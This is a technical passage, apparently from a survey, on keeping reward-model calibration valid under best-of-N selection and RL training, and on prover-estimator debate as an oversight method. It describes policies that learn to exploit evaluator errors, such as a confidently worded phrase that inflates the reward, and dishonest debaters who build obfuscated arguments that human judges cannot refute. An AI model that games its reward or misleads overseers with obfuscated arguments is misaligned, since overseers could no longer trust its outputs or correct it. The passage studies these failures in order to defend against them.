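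Such failures were rare in the tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no curve showed a statistically clear decline. The clearest failure was on MATH-500, with a Tulu reward model that saw only the answers. Its results peaked at N = 4 and were 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model in public data with 32 responses per prompt, all the failures were in code generation.

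Gui and colleagues also tested a remedy. They used half of the labeled data to check whether the top-ranked responses were worse than average and, if so, to choose a limit on N, then tested the limit on the other half. The check predicted where a limit would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. They also prove that data with fewer than N responses per prompt cannot establish that best-of-N is safe, so a certificate for best-of-16 should not be extended to best-of-100.

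### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning can change the distribution much more. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes experiments by Gao and others on over-optimization. Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, a gap opened between the scores from the reward model in use and those from a separate reference model.

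The usual training objective is the expected reward minus λ times a penalty for departing from the original model. If training reached the exact optimum, the density ratio for a response with reward r would be

w = exp(r/λ) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, a response with reward 1 becomes about 22,000 times more common relative to one with reward 0. A tiny error at a rare high score can then dominate, as in the best-of-N example.

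In this ideal case, the ratio for a given prompt depends only on the reward, so two kinds of response with the same score keep the same proportions. Real training adjusts a network's weights, and this can change the proportions because some ways of getting a high score are easier to learn than others. Suppose 98% of the responses scored 0.95 are careful answers, of which 97% are good. The other 2% contain a confident phrase that the evaluator wrongly rewards, and none of them are good. The score is calibrated, because 95% of these responses are good. The language model can add the phrase to any answer, while careful answers are hard to write. If half of the responses scored 0.95 contain the phrase after training, only 48.5% of the responses with that score are good.

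The old certificate was correct, but its family of groups did not include the responses that contain the phrase. Training in effect selects for errors outside the certified family. This can happen without anyone intending it, because any change that raises the score makes the next update more likely to continue in the same direction.

Some errors that matter to a filter are harmless in training. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and some versions compare each reward only with the group's average. Adding half a point to every Hindi score then has no effect on training. An audit for training should look for errors that differ between responses to the same prompt, because those change what the model learns.

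### Two studies of rewards in training

Razin and colleagues studied reward variance, which is how much the rewards differ among the responses that the language model is likely to write to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. If the average variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on the training time is ten times larger.

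The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy reward with higher variance led to better performance than training on the true reward. Razin and colleagues also note that accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading if the benchmark's responses differ from those of the language model being trained.

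The study does not test group guarantees, but it shows what they leave out. An evaluator that scored every response with the average acceptance rate for its prompt would be perfectly multicalibrated on every group defined by prompts alone. A language model could learn nothing from those scores, because all responses to the same prompt would get the same reward.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used calibrated scores to train a model. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, estimates without a reference answer the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They averaged its output over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted it with a two-parameter Platt fit. They fitted the two parameters on 1,024 labeled answers from other language models and kept them fixed during training. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100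 steps on 5,584 problems, sampling eight answers per problem. The table gives its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge with the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision model matched the answer key, and the random reward shows that training alone does not explain the gain. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration. The ordinary judge had the same Platt adjustment, and its deficit of 1.3 points could be noise (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). No run used the decision model without the adjustment.

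More relevantly, the decision model's scores stayed fairly accurate as the language model changed during training. On 25,600 answers from that training, the decision model had an expected calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Its average score stayed four to six points below the true accuracy throughout.

A separate run used the 1,758 problems that the original model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge's average score on these problems was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Its scores were therefore 11 points too high on hard problems, although they were slightly too low on average across all problems. A single adjustment for all problems cannot correct this group error, and a developer could define the group "hard for this model" only because an answer key was available. Training on the judge's scores for 50 steps raised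 accuracy on MATH500 to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, though that gap could be noise.

The judge's calibration also varied by subject. In a separate test on fixed answers, its ECE on code was 0.142 with the adjustment learned from mathematics. Refitting the adjustment on 100 labeled code answers lowered the ECE to 0.090.

Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, report errors by subject and difficulty. However, they neither train with a multicalibrated reward nor bound the error on a family of groups. They trained only once with each reward, using one small language model and only mathematics problems. Neither study therefore shows whether a multigroup guarantee would still hold after training.

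### Keeping the certificate valid

The easiest remedy is to limit the change in distribution by capping N or more strongly penalizing departures from the original model. This also limits how much the system can improve. Another common remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree, but this misses errors that all of them share.

A larger family of groups covers more possible changes and needs only slightly more labels. The difficulties are computation and knowing which features to include. An auditor who had thought of the confident phrase could have tested it before training, but training can produce far more variations than any auditor can list.

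Fresh labels on the current model's responses can reveal an error without anyone guessing the right group, because training makes the errors it exploits more common. Before training, the phrase appeared in only 2% of the responses scored 0.95. Once it appears in half of them, the average residual at that score is about −0.47, which a few dozen labels would reveal. Checking that average after each of 20 updates, with 400 labels per check, takes 8,000 labels. A full audit of 1,000 groups and ten bands after each update would take about 206,000.

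Developers can also reuse old labels by weighting each one by w. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model this way after every few updates of the language model. This significantly outperformed baseline methods in summarization and chatbot tasks. The method requires the probability that the original model gave each response in the training data, which is often unknown for responses from other models.

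Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. For best-of-N, the average of w² is N²/(2N − 1), or about 8.3 for N = 16. If the residuals are about equally variable at every rank, 10,000 old labels then give only as much precision as about 1,200 fresh ones. And if the original model's outputs never included the confident phrase, no weighting of the old labels can show how people would judge it.

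Repeated recalibration corrects the evaluator as the language model changes, but each correction also changes what the language model learns next. The argument that patching must end no longer applies, because it relies on every patch lowering the same Brier score. Here each round has a new distribution, so a patch that lowers the score on one round's responses may raise it on the next round's. The online methods described earlier give guarantees for changing cases, but they need a label for every case they score. They also bound only the average error over the whole sequence, so the evaluator may still be badly wrong on the final model's responses.

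## Outcome indistinguishability in AI debate

Every audit described so far starts with labeled cases, but for some tasks people cannot supply the labels. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a 20,000-line change to a program is correct, or whether a long research report rests on a sound analysis. A developer then has no audit set for checking an evaluator and no reliable reward for training. Debate is one proposed way to get a training signal on such questions. A 2025 version relies on outcome indistinguishability (OI), the requirement that no test in a given class can distinguish real labels from labels drawn at random with the predicted probabilities.

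### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018, Irving and others proposed that two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One debater splits its answer into subclaims and the other attacks one of them. They repeat this with the attacked subclaim until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large code change. The reviewing debater objects to one function, the dispute narrows to a library call, and then to which version of the library the production system uses. The judge can settle that point without reading the rest of the code.

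If the debaters had unlimited computing power, the attacker could always find a false subclaim, but with limited power it may not. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found the obfuscated-arguments problem: a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can locate the error.

For a simple example, let x be the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known fast method on ordinary computers finds its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Picking an interval at random finds the false claim one time in ten, and the chance of picking correctly in all of three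 rounds of splitting is one in a thousand.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, where honest arguments were also long and could fail if a single step was wrong.

### How prover-estimator debate works

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities and doesn't have to find any flaw.

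1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random with that probability and pays the prover a small reward if the draw matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover calls the estimator's probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", connects the subclaims to the claim.
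3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The protocol works out how likely these probabilities make the claim, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains in proportion to the gap if it named the right direction, and loses the same amount if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim as the claim.
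6. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses in proportion to the gap between that verdict and the estimator's probability.

Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.4 and the prover called this too low. If the new probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.9 for the claim, the prover gains 0.5 times the stakes of the round.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a factor ρ each round, so if a lie is exposed late, the estimator loses more than it gained earlier. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the initial reward is 1/256, and the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the three rounds and 1 for the human verdict.

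### Probabilities that the prover cannot beat

Against the prover that claims x is prime, the estimator can give that claim a probability of zero. It then gives each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor, assuming that exactly one interval contains a factor. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 4.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge could check an interval directly. If the prover picks an interval and says the 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the interval has no factor and loses 0.9 when it has one. Since the prover cannot locate the factor either, its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Its average gain is also zero if it says the 90% is too high. The prover gets no initial reward, so lying earns it nothing on average, even though nobody has found the flaw.

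In general, let Y be 1 if the chosen claim is true and 0 if not, and let p be the estimator's probability. Let s be +1 if the prover calls p too low, −1 if it calls p too high, and 0 otherwise. The prover's average gain at the human verdict is

E[s(Y − p)].

This is an average residual, as in multicalibration, but the groups are the claims that this prover would label underestimated or overestimated, so a prover that gains on average is a distinguisher with an advantage.

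Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps all such advantages below a chosen δ. They treat the answers to the q subclaims as one outcome with 2^q possible values, and build the estimator by online gradient descent:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers.
2. Look for a test, built from the prover's own strategy, that tells the true answers from simulated ones with an advantage of at least δ. If there is none, stop.
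3. Shift the probabilities in the direction that reduces this advantage, adjust them so that they are valid probabilities again, and return to step 2.

This resembles patching, and it has to end for a similar reason. A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to the order of 2^q/δ². Each correction runs the test on all 2^q combinations, and the proof allows another factor of 2^q for writing out the whole distribution. The size of each test adds a factor of q, so the estimator's circuit has a size of order

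q · 2^(3q) / δ²,

multiplied by the length of the question. The circuit may consult the prover at every gate.

The value of q · 2^(3q) is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The number of subclaims per round must therefore stay constant as questions get longer, or the estimator's size could grow exponentially.

Nobody can run this construction, because every correction requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable estimator exists, and a developer has to hope that training produces one.

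### Why honest provers need stable arguments

The guarantee against dishonest provers is called soundness. In the version revised in July 2026, if a prover answers a fraction c of questions correctly, some estimator of the size above keeps the prover's average reward below c/ρ^(d+1) + η. The developer can choose η to be as small as they like, with δ = η/(2d + 1).

Completeness is the matching guarantee for honest provers. A prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. If such arguments exist for almost all questions, a prover earns more by being honest than by lying.

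Stability matters because an estimator can also be dishonest. Suppose a claim is true and rests on ten subclaims that must all be true. The estimator gives the claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, and asserts that exactly one subclaim is false. The honest estimator gave these same probabilities for the intervals. Here, each subclaim's probability is off by only 0.1, and after three such rounds the error is 0.001. With the stakes set for ρ = 4, the honest prover then earns 0.001 instead of the 1/256, or about 0.004, that completeness requires.

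An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the main claim's probability by at most ρε. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that is true if most published studies support it. If the prover correctly states that 66 of 99 studies support the claim, the majority is overturned only when at least 17 of those 66 subclaims fail. If the estimator is off by 0.1 on each of the 66, the expected number of failures is 6.6, and the estimated probability of a reversal is at most 6.6/17, or about 0.39. This is about four times the error on each subclaim, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one failure is enough and ρ is 50. When every subclaim must be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

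The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 revision corrected this. The old definition limited the estimator's error on each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, and required the error on the main claim to be smaller than that limit. This didn't account for errors that occur together. For example, an estimator could assign a 10% chance to all 66 studies failing at once. It would be off by 0.1 on each study overall and by 0.1 on the main claim. The revised definition limits the overall error on each subclaim, so it covers this case, and ρ can no longer be below 1.

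Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The first version also showed how to make arguments stable by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence. But safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post that its author had not had checked by anyone who works on debate, argues that a prover can supply correlated evidence that looks independent.

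The upper bound on the estimator's size can also be enormous. If there are three rounds with nine subclaims each, six of them true and a majority needed, then ρ is 3 and the honest reward is 1/81. To keep η at 1% of that reward, δ must be about 0.00002. The formula then gives a size of about 4 × 10¹⁸, ignoring constants and the length of the question. A much smaller estimator may be enough, but the theorem does not show that, at realistic sizes, the estimator needs only about as much computation as the prover.

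### Debate compared with an audit

In prover-estimator debate, the prover serves as the class of tests for the estimator, instead of an auditor choosing the tests. The developer doesn't have to guess which features matter, because training should lead the prover to look for whatever errors it can exploit.

The guarantee therefore covers only one prover on one distribution of questions, and the developer has to adapt the estimator whenever the prover changes. For this reason, in the theory, the prover commits to a strategy first, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. An estimator could also be badly wrong on a group of questions that the prover cannot recognize, even if an outside auditor could find the error with a simple list of languages and subjects.

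Debate needs far less human judgment per question. In prover-estimator debate, a person judges only the last claim. For debate in general, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s gates can answer a question, a judge need inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a suitable debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates. An audit of 1,000 groups took about 10,000 labels, but those labels measured the evaluator's errors directly, whereas the verdict at the end of a debate does so only for the last claim.

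Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked, since a prover that often answers wrongly should earn less than a known threshold. This check requires a strong estimator, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high reward against a weak one. A high reward therefore has the same limitation as a search that finds no violated group using a learner of unknown quality.

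### Has the protocol solved obfuscation?

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary on the Alignment Forum, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. She had always seen completeness as the difficulty, since a judge can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct.

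Irving agreed with her first comment. He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. He hoped for more debates with human participants and for datasets designed to probe the problem.

Barnes was commenting on the first version, but her objection still largely applies to the corrected one. With ρ = 10, the revised definition allows an argument with ten essential subclaims. The honest prover's guaranteed reward after three rounds is then only 1/10,000, so the training signal is no better than it would be from checking subclaims at random.

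Other readers asked about the assumptions. One asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory is about two similar models, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator cannot defend against. Another asked about systematic human bias, and Irving acknowledged that it can make the whole scheme unsafe even if the debate works well.

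Li and colleagues, including one of the original authors, have since shown that stable arguments do not require indistinguishability. In their October 2026 protocol, the prover marks each subclaim true or false and loses immediately if the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it can compute from the argument's structure. If the prover lied about the 99 studies, at least 17 of the 66 it marked as supportive are false, so a random pick among those 66 finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1/64 for three rounds with ρ = 4.

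This protocol covers the same class of problems and works for each question instead of on average. The opponent needs no probabilities tailored to a particular prover, so it can handle 99 subclaims per round. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only query human judgments, without knowing how people reach them, needs on the order of ρ^d queries. All such protocols therefore need many queries for long arguments in which every step matters, which supports Barnes's objection.

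### A first experiment with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate. Their paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the corrected theory. Both debaters started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words, and each debate was about whether a proposed answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

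Guan and Hou trained the estimator for up to 100 iterations to lower its Brier score on subclaims that the larger models had labeled. Every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover with GRPO, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for splits that led to correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters were similarly noisy. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

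Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not reliably turn into something models can learn, and argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. The evidence that it is structural is weak. If the prover cannot split a claim sensibly, the experiment does not test the incentives, and even the largest model they used is tiny by late-2026 standards. They list model size and computing power among the study's limitations. The abstract also describes agents that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

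The set-up also differed from the theory. The estimator learned from labels on individual subclaims, which would not be available for questions too hard to judge. It was trained to be calibrated on those labels, not to resist the prover. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments or report whether debate led to more correct final answers. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to get working with small models, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a capable estimator could learn probabilities that a capable prover cannot beat.

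Simpler forms of debate have had some success. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution to a coding or logic problem. In three of five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges, including the critic gave better reward labels than letting the proposer defend its answer alone.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that debaters will learn the strategies the theorems describe. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. In one of their examples, opposed debaters can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They also show that if the debaters would make at most D mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to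 k × D. Their model has no estimator, so these results do not apply directly here, but the noisy verdicts in Guan and Hou's experiment could have had a similar effect.
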